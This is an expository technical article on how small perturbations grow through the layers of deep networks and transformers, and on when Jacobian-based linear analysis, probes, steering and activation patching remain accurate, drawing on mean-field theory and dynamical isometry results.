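# Growth of small perturbations across the layers of deep networks, and whether it limits linear analysis

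## What it means for a perturbation to grow, and what linear analysis assumes

A deep neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, the activations of the layer before, and produces a new list. A perturbation is a small change to the input or to the activations at one layer. It changes what the later layers compute, and the difference may grow from layer to layer, die away or level off.

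People who train networks care about perturbations because error signals travel backwards through the same layers during training, and can explode or vanish on the way. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output, care about them for a different reason. Networks are nonlinear, so doubling a change to the input need not double the change to the output, and two changes made together need not have the sum of their separate effects. Matrices are much easier to reason about, so many interpretability methods replace some part of the network with a matrix. A natural worry is that deep networks amplify small differences, and that a linear description of them must therefore soon become inaccurate.

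How much a perturbation grows is a separate question from how well a linear approximation predicts its effect. A perturbation can grow a lot across layers while the linear prediction remains accurate.

### From layers to the Jacobian

In a fully connected network, the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result. Common choices are ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, which is steepest at zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1.

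Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a different plan. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes a layer of such a model as

x_next = x + f(x)

where x is the residual stream and f is the layer's own computation. That computation consists of an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small fully connected network, which works on each position alone. The bare x on the right is the skip connection: it carries the layer's input forward unchanged, and the layer only adds to it.

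Written like this, the stack looks like a system evolving in time, with each layer as one time step. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) uses this analogy for fully connected classifiers but notes that it is inexact, because each layer applies its own weights and the number of activations may differ between layers. Language models also evolve along a second sequence of steps, because they generate text one token at a time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls trajectories through the layers for one token "vertical" and those from one generated token to the next "horizontal". Small differences can grow along either, but only growth along vertical trajectories concerns depth.

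Now pick one input, run the network on it, and record the activations everywhere. Then add a small vector δ at some layer. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, goes through what happens next in a fully connected network. The weight matrix W turns δ into Wδ, and the activation curve multiplies each entry by its slope at the recorded point. With those slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D, the next layer's activations change by approximately D·W·δ. The matrix D·W is the Jacobian of that layer, the table of first derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a stack of L layers the chain rule gives

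J = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁

The product of the layer Jacobians, J, is the exact derivative of the whole stack of layers at one point. Using it to predict the effect of a finite perturbation δ is an approximation. The linear prediction is Jδ, and the remainder is the true effect minus this prediction. In a smooth network, the prediction is proportional to δ, while the remainder grows with the square of δ's size when δ is small, so the relative error is roughly proportional to the size of the perturbation. The linear range is the largest perturbation size for which the remainder stays below a stated share of the effect, such as 10%.

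Moon works through one example with actual weights, using a toy network with a single input and two hidden layers of two units each. At an input of 0.5, the units' derivatives with respect to the input are 0.740 and −0.238 in the first hidden layer and 0.464 and 0.073 in the second. A tiny change to the input therefore has about 0.78 of its original length at the first hidden layer and 0.47 at the second. When the input moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the linear prediction for the second layer is off by about 2% of the true change. When the input moves from 0.5 to 1, a step ten times as long, the error rises to about 20%.

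For a transformer, the Jacobian of a layer is the identity matrix plus the derivative of f. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) starts from this form. Because attention spreads a change at one token position to later positions, the Jacobian can be computed for a single position or for the whole context, and the two give different numbers. Jaca and colleagues find that the largest stretch an attention step applies to the whole sequence increases roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Growth rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both perturb a single position or both perturb the whole context.

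### Putting a number on growth

A matrix turns the unit sphere of perturbations into an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values, and the perpendicular directions in the sphere that map to those axes are its singular directions. A perturbation along a singular direction with singular value 3 becomes three times as long.

A Jacobian with thousands of singular values can stretch perturbations by different amounts in different directions. The largest singular value gives the worst case, which is the growth of a perturbation in the most sensitive direction. For a perturbation in a random direction, the expected squared length is multiplied by the mean of the squared singular values, so the root mean square singular value describes typical growth. (Jaca and colleagues report the mean of the squares as an average stretching factor, so one must take its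 square root before comparing it with a largest singular value.) Typical growth can be far below the worst case. For example, if the Jacobian for a 4,096-dimensional activation has one singular value of 64 and all the others are zero, perturbations in one direction grow 64-fold and those perpendicular to it disappear. Typical growth is then 64/√4,096 = 1, the same as for a network that leaves perturbations unchanged.

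The gap between average and worst-case stretch tends to widen with depth. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) analyzes a wide stack of linear layers with random Gaussian weights, scaled so that the mean squared singular value of the whole product is exactly 1. The largest squared singular value still grows with the number of layers L, roughly as e·L when L is large. For 32 layers the formula gives about 88, so the worst-case stretch is about 9.4, even though random perturbations keep their length on average. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) shows the same effect numerically for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices: most singular values of the product fall close to zero, while a long tail of large ones remains. If each layer is instead a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), every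 singular value of the product is 1, so the average and worst-case stretch are equal at any depth.

Growth compounds from layer to layer, so the convenient measure is a logarithm:

growth exponent = (1/L) · ln(length after L layers / length before)

An exponent of 0.1 means about 10.5% growth per layer and a factor of roughly 25 over 32 layers. A negative exponent means shrinkage. This quantity is called the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) define one exponent for each singular value of the Jacobian. The exponent for the largest singular value is the maximal exponent, which Storm and colleagues map for their classifiers.

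The qualifier "finite-time" matters because a Lyapunov exponent, in the theory of dynamical systems, is the average growth rate as the number of steps goes to infinity. A positive exponent is a defining feature of chaos. The models Farid considers have between 6 and about 100 layers, so, as Ostrow and colleagues note, this limit does not exist for them.

In the limit of infinite depth, the exponent would be the same for every typical starting point, but at finite depth it varies with the input. Storm and colleagues add that some inputs can have large positive exponents even when the average over inputs is zero, so a single growth exponent for "the network" is always an average over some set of inputs. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) prove that, for products of random weight matrices with units switched off at random, the expected exponent at depth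 L equals its limit plus a correction proportional to 1/L. They also observe that convergence is slow in practice. An exponent measured over a few dozen layers is therefore best read as a summary of only those layers.

Averaging the worst-case exponents of individual layers gives only an upper bound on the exponent for the whole stack. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of a perturbation and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound on growth across the pair is a factor of 4, but together they leave every perturbation unchanged. Growth comes close to the bound only if the directions in which one layer's output is most stretched are the ones to which the next layer is most sensitive. Fernando and Guitchounts find that in trained language models these two sets of directions overlap at or near chance level.

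Growth can also be measured either in absolute terms or relative to the size of the activations. The two measures can differ because the residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth as each layer adds to it. If a perturbation doubles while the activation vector triples, the perturbation has grown in absolute terms but shrunk by a third relative to the activations. Farid's relative exponent accounts for this by subtracting the logarithm of the stream's growth factor from the logarithm of the largest singular value.

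It makes sense to measure a perturbation relative to the activation because a transformer normalizes the vector before each attention and feed-forward step, typically by dividing it by its root mean square size. Jaca and colleagues derive the Jacobian of this operation, which removes the part of the perturbation that points along the activation vector and divides the rest by the activation's size. The change in the next block's input therefore depends on the perturbation's size relative to the activation, rather than on its absolute size.

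### Growth and nonlinearity are different things

In a network that applies one matrix after another, with no nonlinear activations, the Jacobian is the product of the matrices. It is the same at every input, so the linear prediction is exact for a perturbation of any size. The perturbation can still grow exponentially with depth. If every layer multiplies its input by 1.2, then 32 layers multiply a perturbation by 342. The stack of Gaussian matrices in Pennington and colleagues also has no linearization error, although it strongly amplifies perturbations in a few directions.

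ReLU networks respond linearly to perturbations over limited regions. Haas and colleagues use the fact that, for a fixed set of active units, the Jacobian of such a network is exactly a product of weight matrices with diagonal masks between them. As long as a perturbation leaves every unit on the same side of zero, the linear approximation is exact, however much the perturbation grows. Errors begin when a unit switches on or off. Growth matters then, because a perturbation that has become large by layer 20 will flip more units there than a small one would.

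Conversely, a perturbation can shrink even when the linear prediction is inaccurate. A single tanh unit has slope 1 at zero, so linear analysis predicts that raising its input from 0 to 3 will raise its output by 3. The output actually rises by 0.995, so the perturbation shrinks to about a third of its size and the linear prediction is about three times too large.

Jaca and colleagues added perturbations of different sizes around a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and measured their length through the layers. The length rose quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and fell in the last ones. In the middle layers, it was proportional to the starting length raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where an exactly linear response gives 1. So these perturbations had grown a good deal, but their length was still proportional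 to their starting length. The experiment compared only lengths, though, and a linear prediction also specifies a direction. The proportionality failed at the smallest starting sizes because rounding in 16-bit arithmetic kept the measured differences above a minimum size.

### A network with one number per layer

Growth does affect linear prediction all the same, and a model small enough to solve by hand shows the mechanism. Let the activation be a single number h, and let every layer compute

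h → a·h + b·h²

Here, an input of h = 0 stays at 0 through every layer. Each layer has slope a at zero, so if the input is perturbed by δ, the linear prediction after L layers is a^L·δ. The coefficient b measures the curvature of a layer.

To find the remainder, follow the errors one layer at a time. After k layers the perturbation has a size of about a^k·δ. The next layer's quadratic term adds an error of b·a^(2k)·δ², and the L − 1 − k layers after it multiply that error by a^(L−1−k). Adding up the contributions of all layers and dividing by the linear prediction gives, to leading order,

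remainder / linear prediction ≈ (b·δ/a)·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(L−1)) = b·δ·(a^L − 1)/(a(a − 1))

As a tends to 1, the expression tends to b·δ·L. In the middle sum, each layer contributes a relative error proportional to the perturbation's size when it reaches that layer.

With b = 0.1, the perturbation at which the error reaches 10% is as follows.

| a | Growth factor over 32 layers | Largest δ for a 10% error, 32 layers | Largest δ for a 10% error, 64 layers |
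|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1.2 | 342 | 0.0007 | 0.000002 |

The rows have the same curvature and differ only in growth, which changes the linear range by a factor of about 130 at 32 layers. Growth also determines the effect of extra depth. If perturbations shrink, another 32 layers leave the linear range almost unchanged, because by then the perturbation is too small for the curvature to matter. If they keep their size, doubling the depth halves the linear range. If they grow, the linear range falls exponentially with depth.

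So growth shrinks the linear range, but the limit looks less severe when the perturbation is measured at the output. With a = 1.2, a perturbation of 0.0007 reaches the output with a size of 0.24, whereas with a = 0.9, one of 0.093 shrinks to 0.003. In the growing network, the linear prediction holds until the perturbation is large enough for the last few layers to respond noticeably nonlinearly. That size hardly depends on depth, but growth means that a smaller initial perturbation can reach it. A researcher who is free to choose δ can always make it small enough for the linear prediction to hold, at least until rounding error interferes. The difficulty arises when the question fixes the size of the change, for instance when a researcher wants to know what happens if one input's activation replaces another's.

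### What one number leaves out

A real layer acts in thousands of directions, which can make the linear range smaller than the scalar model suggests. Take two numbers per layer, with u → 0.9·u and v → 1.2·v + 0.1·u², and perturb only u, by δ. The Jacobian at zero shrinks this perturbation to 3.4% of its size over 32 layers and predicts no change in v. But the squared term adds a small amount to v at every layer, and v grows. The remainder reaches 10% of the linear prediction when δ is about 0.00004, so the linear range is even smaller than in the growing scalar network, although the perturbation has a negative growth exponent. The linear range therefore depends on both the perturbation's own growth and the growth of any direction the remainder can enter. Errors from different layers can also point in different directions and partly cancel, which they cannot do in the scalar model with positive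 a and b.

Normalization counteracts runaway growth. In the scalar model, h can increase without limit, but a normalized network feeds each block a vector of roughly constant length, so a perturbation cannot push the block's input arbitrarily far from its usual range. However, dividing a vector by its length is nonlinear and adds its own remainder.

Skip connections carry a perturbation forward unchanged, so all the curvature of a layer is in f. Where f adds little compared with the residual stream, the layer stays close to the identity and a stays close to 1. Whether the perturbation gets longer depends on the direction of the block's response. Jaca and colleagues write the squared length after the layer as the squared length of the perturbation, plus the squared length of the block's response to it, plus twice the inner product of the perturbation and the response. The last term is negative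 when the response points against the perturbation.

Trained language models seem to contain such responses. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream and found that in five of seven model families the additions partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Scaling one layer's addition up or down strengthened or weakened the next layer's opposition.

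### Four things people mean by "linear"

Interpretability researchers use the word for four different operations, and only some of them send anything through the layers.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on the activations of one layer to recover, say, the grammatical number of a noun. Later layers play no part in this, so a probe on layer 10 would be just as accurate if the network amplified perturbations a millionfold after that layer. Propagation matters when someone infers that the network uses the information recovered with the probe. Patrawala and colleagues argue that the residual stream at any one layer holds both lasting content and content that the next layer is about to remove, and that a method confined to a single layer cannot separate them.

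Using a Jacobian to predict a perturbation's effect on later layers depends entirely on how the perturbation propagates. The same is true of gradient-based estimates, since the gradient of one output number is a single row of a Jacobian. The size of the predicted effect depends on the Jacobian's singular values, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on whether the perturbation is within the linear range. This is the use of linear analysis for which the scalar model is a fair warning. A Jacobian is also specific to the input at which it is computed, so a prediction for one sentence may not hold for another.

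A third practice is to fit one linear map between two layers over many inputs. For example, one can collect the activations at layers 5 and 20 for thousands of texts and find the matrix that best predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The tuned lens, a tool for decoding a model's middle layers into words, learns such a map. The map does stand in for the layers between, but it summarizes differences between whole inputs, which are not small perturbations, so it need not resemble the Jacobian at any one input. For the function h → h², the slope at each point is 2h, but the best-fitting line over inputs spread evenly around zero is flat. Fernando and Guitchounts distinguish their own measurements, which use exact Jacobians at individual inputs, from earlier work on maps fitted to whole populations of activations.

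Averaging Jacobians over inputs, as the Jacobian lens does to read middle layers, raises a similar problem. Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. For example, quarter turns to the left and right both preserve every length, but their average is the zero matrix. The growth exponent at individual inputs is therefore of little use for determining the error of a fitted or averaged map, which has to be measured directly on held-out inputs.

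Steering adds a vector to the activations and then runs the real network, so only the addition is linear. It makes no linear prediction and therefore has no remainder, although growth still affects how strongly the vector acts on the output. Anyone who expects twice the vector to have twice the effect, or two vectors together to have the sum of their effects, is again assuming linearity. Patrawala and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such extrapolation. They found that the next layer's opposition to an addition rose almost in proportion to the addition's size until they had doubled it, and then began to weaken. They suggest that this might explain why steering sometimes requires very large vectors, up to ten times a feature's highest natural value, but they did not test the idea.

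In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with its value from another input and run the rest of the network, so the resulting effect is exact, as it is with steering. Gradient-based estimates of patching take less computation, but they are Jacobian predictions and can be inaccurate.

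## Random networks, with and without skip connections

The scalar model took the growth factor a as given. For a network with random weights, theorists can calculate it from the size of the weights and the shape of the activation function. Networks usually start training from random weights, so the calculation describes them before training. It also gives a baseline for identifying what training changes. The calculation uses mean-field theory, which replaces the thousands of activations in a layer with a few averages. The averages become exact as layers get wider.

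### Lengths and distances in a fully connected network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer below. The biases (the constants that each layer adds) have variance σ_b². They then follow h, the number that enters a unit's activation function φ. Since h is a sum of many independent terms, its values across a wide layer follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The mean of h² over the layer, q, is then all one needs to know about the length of the vector. From one layer to the next it changes as

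q_next = σ_w² · E[φ(√q·z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. With tanh units, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. If there are no biases and σ_w is below 1, q* is zero and every input dies away. If σ_w is above 1, short vectors get longer and long ones shorter until they reach q*.

Comparing two inputs takes one more number, the correlation c between their two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Once both vectors have settled at q*, the correlation follows its own recursion:

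c_next = (σ_w² · E[φ(u₁)·φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation c. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the recursion at that point, which is

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q*·z)²]

The squared distance between two vectors of equal length is proportional to 1 − c, so each layer multiplies a small squared distance by χ. χ is also the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian. A random perturbation therefore grows by a factor of √χ per layer, and its growth exponent is ½·ln χ.

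When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where nearby inputs converge and all inputs look alike after enough layers. When χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs move apart and c settles at a value below 1 that depends only on the weights and biases. With very large weights, that value is 0, so any two inputs end up perpendicular, however similar they were. The line χ = 1 between the phases is called the "edge of chaos". Poole and colleagues call the behaviour above it transient chaos because the network has a finite number of layers. Correlations typically take about 20 layers to get close to their final value, much longer than lengths do.

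Suppose that χ = 1.2 and that two inputs start out separated by 0.001 of their length. The separation grows by a factor of √1.2, or about 9.5%, per layer. At that rate, it is still only 0.018 of their length after 32 layers, and it would take ln(1000)/(½·ln 1.2) ≈ 76 layers to reach their full length. Growth cannot continue at that rate forever, because both vectors have a fixed length, and two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are only √2 apart.

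### What the theory implies for linear prediction

The recursions also show how good the linear prediction is on the way there. Poole and colleagues follow a curve of inputs, a circle, through the layers and derive how its curvature κ changes. In units that remove the width of the layer,

κ²_next = 3χ₂/χ² + κ²/χ

where χ₂ is the same average as χ but with the second derivative of φ in place of the first. Stretching by χ straightens the curve, and the bends in the activation function put new curvature in. A curve departs from its tangent by about ½·κ·s² after a distance s, and the tangent is the linear prediction. The remainder is thus about ½·κ·s as a share of the prediction, and working through the recursion gives

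(remainder / linear prediction)² ≈ (3χ₂/4χ) · (s₀² + s₁² + … + s²_{L−1})

where s_k is the size of the perturbation after k layers. As in the scalar model, each layer contributes an error in proportion to the size at which the perturbation reaches it. But the errors of random layers point in unrelated directions, so their squares add. At the edge of chaos, doubling the depth therefore shrinks the linear range by about 30%, whereas in the scalar model with a = 1 it shrank by half. In the ordered phase the sum converges and extra depth hardly matters. In the chaotic phase the linear range falls exponentially with depth.

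The table applies this to a network with no biases and σ_w² = 2.01, which gives χ = 1.2. Its activation function is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, for which the averages have closed forms. Separations are given as fractions of the activation length and start at 0.001.

| Layer | Predicted separation | Actual separation | Remainder as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
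| 20 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 1% |
| 40 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 6% |
| 60 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 36% |
| 76 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 1.3 | about 100% |

The remainder passes 10% at around layer 45, when the perturbation has grown 60-fold but is still only about 6% of the length of the activations. Up to that point, linear analysis works well on a chaotic network. At layer 60, the perturbation's length is within about 2% of the predicted length, but the prediction is wrong by more than a third because the true perturbation has turned away from the predicted direction. A linearity test that compares only lengths, like the one Jaca and colleagues ran on a reasoning model, would miss this error.

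### ReLU networks grow without becoming chaotic

For ReLU, half the units have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so χ = σ_w²/2. With σ_w² = 4, the squared length of a small perturbation doubles at every layer, and after 32 layers the perturbation is 65,536 times as long. Without biases, q also doubles at every layer, so the activations grow by the same factor and the perturbation's growth is not a sign of chaos. Relative to the activations, the perturbation slowly shrinks, because the angle between any two inputs closes a little at each layer, at a rate that does not depend on the size of the weights.

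The reason is that doubling ReLU's input doubles its output, so multiplying all the weights by a constant only multiplies the final activations by a constant. Tanh flattens out, which holds the length of the activation vector steady while perturbations perpendicular to it can keep growing. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, separate the two effects by using one factor for changes in length and another for perpendicular perturbations. For ReLU, both factors are σ_w²/2. In the error-function network of the table, the perpendicular factor is 1.2, while an excess in squared length shrinks to about 43% of its previous value at each layer.

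Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, show that rescaling the layers of any trainable network can make its Jacobians grow at any exponential rate without changing its predictions. This is another reason to measure growth relative to the activations. They propose a measure that such rescaling does not change: the root mean square singular value of the Jacobian, times the length of the activations where the perturbation enters, divided by their length where the result is measured.

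ReLU also has a linear range of an unusual kind. Its errors come only from units that switch on or off, and in a wide layer a few units always sit very close to zero. If a random perturbation has relative size r, a fraction r/π of the units switch. With 32 layers of 4,096 units and r = 0.001, that comes to about 42 units. A short calculation with Gaussian averages gives the typical remainder per layer, as a share of the prediction:

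√(4r/(3π)) ≈ 0.65·√r

For r = 0.001, this is 2% per layer and, since the squares of the per-layer errors add, about 12% over 32 layers. Because of the square root, halving the perturbation reduces the error by only about 30%, compared with 50% in a smooth network. The error-function network above, at the same starting size, has an error of only a few percent at layer 32, so a random ReLU network with no relative growth can have a narrower linear range than a chaotic network with smooth units.

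### Growth can help a linear readout

The results of Poole and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier can do well on the last layer of a chaotic network, which would mean that growth does not make linear methods useless in general. As the circle of inputs passes through a chaotic network, its length grows exponentially, but its curvature settles at a constant value, whereas simple magnification would reduce the curvature. The circle must therefore turn back and forth more and more often, and it spreads into many dimensions of the activation space.

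A linear readout can fit many functions from a curve like this. Poole and colleagues used linear regression on the network's output activations to fit functions of position on the circle. Deeper networks allowed closer fits, mostly because they could reproduce rapidly varying functions. A network with one hidden layer could not, and widening that layer to 10,000 units did not reduce its error on those functions. They also proved that in a single hidden layer the length of the curve per unit can grow at most as the square root of the width, whatever the weights.

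They also ran the argument backwards, from the last layer to the input. A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat boundary there, but the same boundary is curved in the input space, and in some directions its curvature grows exponentially with the number of layers. So even a random network can flatten a highly curved boundary between two sets of inputs.

This shows that such boundaries exist, but not that the boundary between photographs of cats and dogs, for example, is one of them. A chaotic network also separates two noisy copies of the same photograph, so a readout that depends on fine distinctions will also pick up noise. Still, the growth of perturbations that narrows the range over which a Jacobian is accurate can make a linear readout after those layers more powerful.

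### An average stretch of 1 can hide a large maximum

So far, χ has described a perturbation in a random direction. Over L layers the mean squared singular value is χ^L, so at χ = 1 it stays at 1 however deep the network is. Pennington and colleagues calculated the whole distribution of singular values around that mean. Their result for linear layers, where the largest squared singular value grows as about e·L, carries over to nonlinear networks with a correction for the share p of units on the sloping part of their activation curve. For Gaussian weights at χ = 1,

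largest squared singular value ≈ (e/p)·L

For ReLU, p is one half. Over 32 layers the formula gives about 174, so the network stretches the most sensitive direction about 13-fold, a growth exponent of 0.08 per layer, while leaving the average squared length unchanged. Over 200 layers, the stretch is about 33-fold and the exponent is only 0.017, because the stretch grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially. A positive maximal exponent at a single depth therefore does not prove that the network is chaotic.

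Orthogonal weight matrices can remove this spread, but only with the right activation function. Pennington and colleagues show that in a deep network with orthogonal weights and χ = 1, the largest squared singular value is about e·L·(1 − p)/p. ReLU still has p = ½, so orthogonal weights only reduce the largest stretch over 32 layers from 13 to about 9. Hard tanh is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside, so keeping the activations small can bring p as close to 1 as desired. At p = 0.9, the largest stretch over 32 layers is about 3. At p = 0.99, it stays close to 1 until the network is around 100 layers deep.

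Pennington and colleagues call the state in which all singular values are close to 1 dynamical isometry. It preserves the lengths of perturbations and the angles between them. Maintaining it to depth L requires p to be about 1 − 1/L, so nearly all units operate on the linear part of their activation function. Perturbations grow little in such a network, and the remainders are small, because the network is nearly linear.

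The difference between average and maximum growth affects training. Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, all starting from χ = 1. The most isometric tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The isometry lasted for some time into training, and it lasted best when the networks started slightly short of perfect isometry.

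### Why skip connections slow growth down

With a skip connection, a perturbation δ becomes δ plus the block's response to it. If the block has random weights, the response is on average perpendicular to δ, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add. Philipp and colleagues trace the effect of skip connections on gradients to this fact. Each layer multiplies the mean squared length of the perturbation by

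1 + (mean squared stretch of the block)

This is never less than 1, so random perturbations do not shrink on average. How fast they grow depends on how the second term changes with depth.

In a transformer that normalizes the input of each block, the second term shrinks with depth, because each block responds to the perturbation's size relative to the stream, and the stream gets longer. Each random block adds about the same amount to the stream's squared length, so the squared length grows linearly with depth and the second term is proportional to 1/l at layer l.

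In the simplest case the factor is exactly 1 + 1/l. Over 32 layers the product is (2/1)·(3/2)·(4/3)·…·(33/32), in which everything cancels except 33. Compare a constant factor of 2, which is also where 1 + 1/l starts:

| Factor at layer l | Growth over 32 layers | Growth over 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 + 1/√l | about 4,500 | about 350,000 |
| 1 + 1/l | 33 | 65 |

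The last row, with the factor 1 + 1/l, is polynomial growth. Its growth exponent at 32 layers is still positive, at (ln 33)/32 = 0.11, the same as for steady growth of 11.5% per layer. Distinguishing the two requires comparing different depths. At 64 layers, the exponent falls to 0.065 for the polynomial growth but stays at 0.11 for steady growth.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, carries out this calculation for transformers with attention. He assumes that attention starts out spread evenly over all positions and that the angle between every pair of token vectors is the same. To a first approximation, attention increases the stream's length but leaves the mean squared size of a perturbation unchanged, and the perturbation's growth comes from the small fully connected networks. Its mean squared size after b blocks grows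 as b^ζ, where ζ is the share of the stream's growth in squared length that comes from the fully connected networks, and so is at most 1.

For the vision transformer's standard initial weights, ζ is about 0.66. The formula then gives a 3.1-fold increase in the typical length of a perturbation between block 4 and block 128. Over the same blocks, the stream becomes √32 ≈ 5.7 times as long. Typical perturbations in this untrained transformer therefore grow in absolute terms but lose almost half their size relative to the activations, so the worry that depth amplifies small differences does not apply to them.

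Alekseev tested the theory on real images, using a vision transformer with 128 blocks. In the middle and deep blocks, the predicted mean squared stretch was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value, even though real images do not satisfy its assumption about angles. The theory does not cover language models, because their tokens attend only to earlier ones, while each position in this image model attends to all others.

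The middle row of the table covers networks with a bounded activation function and no normalization. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied fully connected networks of this kind with skip connections. With tanh units, each block's output is bounded, so the squared length of the stream again grows linearly. But as the stream gets longer, more units reach the flat part of tanh, and the share still on the steep part falls only as 1/√l. The layers' growth factors multiply to something like e^√L, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Alekseev finds the same law in transformers that use a tanh-like function in place of normalization. In his short training runs, these models learned more slowly as depth increased, and at large enough depth they failed to learn, while the normalized ones kept about the same pace.

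Skip connections also slow the loss of information about the input. In a plain tanh network, the angle between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially fast with depth. Yang and Schoenholz prove that with skip connections the approach is only polynomial. A deep enough network still loses the original angles, but the networks people use are far shallower than that.

The polynomial growth of a typical perturbation does not determine how a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) extends the calculation of the full range of singular values to networks with skip connections. It shows that these networks can achieve dynamical isometry with any activation function, including ReLU. Pennington and colleagues had ruled it out for plain ReLU networks.

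### When exponential growth returns

Neither a skip connection nor normalization alone guarantees slow growth. Yang and Schoenholz found one exception among their own networks with skip connections, where gradients grow exponentially with depth if the network uses ReLU units, weights after the nonlinearity and no normalization. The block's response is then proportional to its input, so the second term does not fall as the stream vector gets longer. The activations grow at the same exponential rate as the gradients, so this is growth without chaos, as in the plain ReLU network. Philipp and colleagues report that gradients also explode in several common fully connected networks with normalization and no skip connections, and that normalization can make the explosion worse.

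Chaos returns when the norm of the residual stream stops growing with depth. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, study random transformers in which the skip connection passes on slightly less than the full input. Each block's output has weight α and its input has weight √(1 − α²), so the norm settles at a fixed value, as in a plain tanh network. Every layer then has the same effect on a perturbation, which grows or decays exponentially with depth.

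Cowsik and colleagues treat the token vectors of one text as particles that move from layer to layer. Attention averages over the tokens, which pulls them together, but the fully connected networks can push them apart if the weights are large enough. With α² = 1/8 and tanh units, the tokens collapse onto a single line when σ_w is below about 2. Above that, they move apart until the angle between every pair is the same. These are the same ordered and chaotic phases, but for tokens within one text instead of two separate inputs.

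A plain network has a single boundary at χ = 1, where inputs begin to separate and gradients begin to explode. In transformers, these two changes happen at different boundaries, so there are four phases. Tokens can converge while the Jacobian, taken over the whole context, grows exponentially, or tokens can separate while the Jacobian shrinks. Cowsik and colleagues assign an exponent to each effect and find that the two exponents before training predict the final test loss well, with the lowest loss where both are zero.

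The exponents also approach zero as α shrinks, which explains why it helps to weaken the blocks as networks get deeper. A common choice for a network of L layers is to make α proportional to 1/√L. Each layer then multiplies the mean squared perturbation by roughly 1 + 1/L, so the whole network multiplies it by roughly (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than 2.72 at any depth.

Exponential growth could also return if the weights are not random. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) study how large activations and gradients could become for any weights within a given range. A block's output can grow as some power of its input's length, and their bound on the activations depends on that power. The bound is polynomial in depth if the power is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and doubly exponential if it is above 1. The power can exceed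 1 when a block multiplies parts of its input by each other.

A block that normalizes its input has power 0, so the stream can grow at most linearly with depth, but the guarantee for perturbations is much weaker. Gu and colleagues bound the gradients by multiplying together the largest possible stretch at each layer. If each block could return a response as long as the perturbation, the bound would be a factor of 2 per layer, or 4.3 billion over 32 layers (the first row of the table). A network would reach this bound only if every block's response pointed along the perturbation. Random blocks essentially never do this, but the architecture does not rule it out. The bound covers all possible weights, and a particular network may be far below it.

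Attention can be chaotic without fully connected layers, at least when the same weights are applied repeatedly. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) treats tokens as particles moving under attention with fixed query, key and value matrices, which determine which tokens influence each other and how. In simulations of 60 particles, 26 Lyapunov exponents were above 0.01, so small differences grew in many independent directions. By contrast, in Cowsik and colleagues' transformers, where each layer has new random weights, attention alone makes all tokens collapse onto a line. Real transformers also have different weights in each layer, but those weights are not drawn independently. How the particle model behaves when the weights vary from layer to layer is still an open question.

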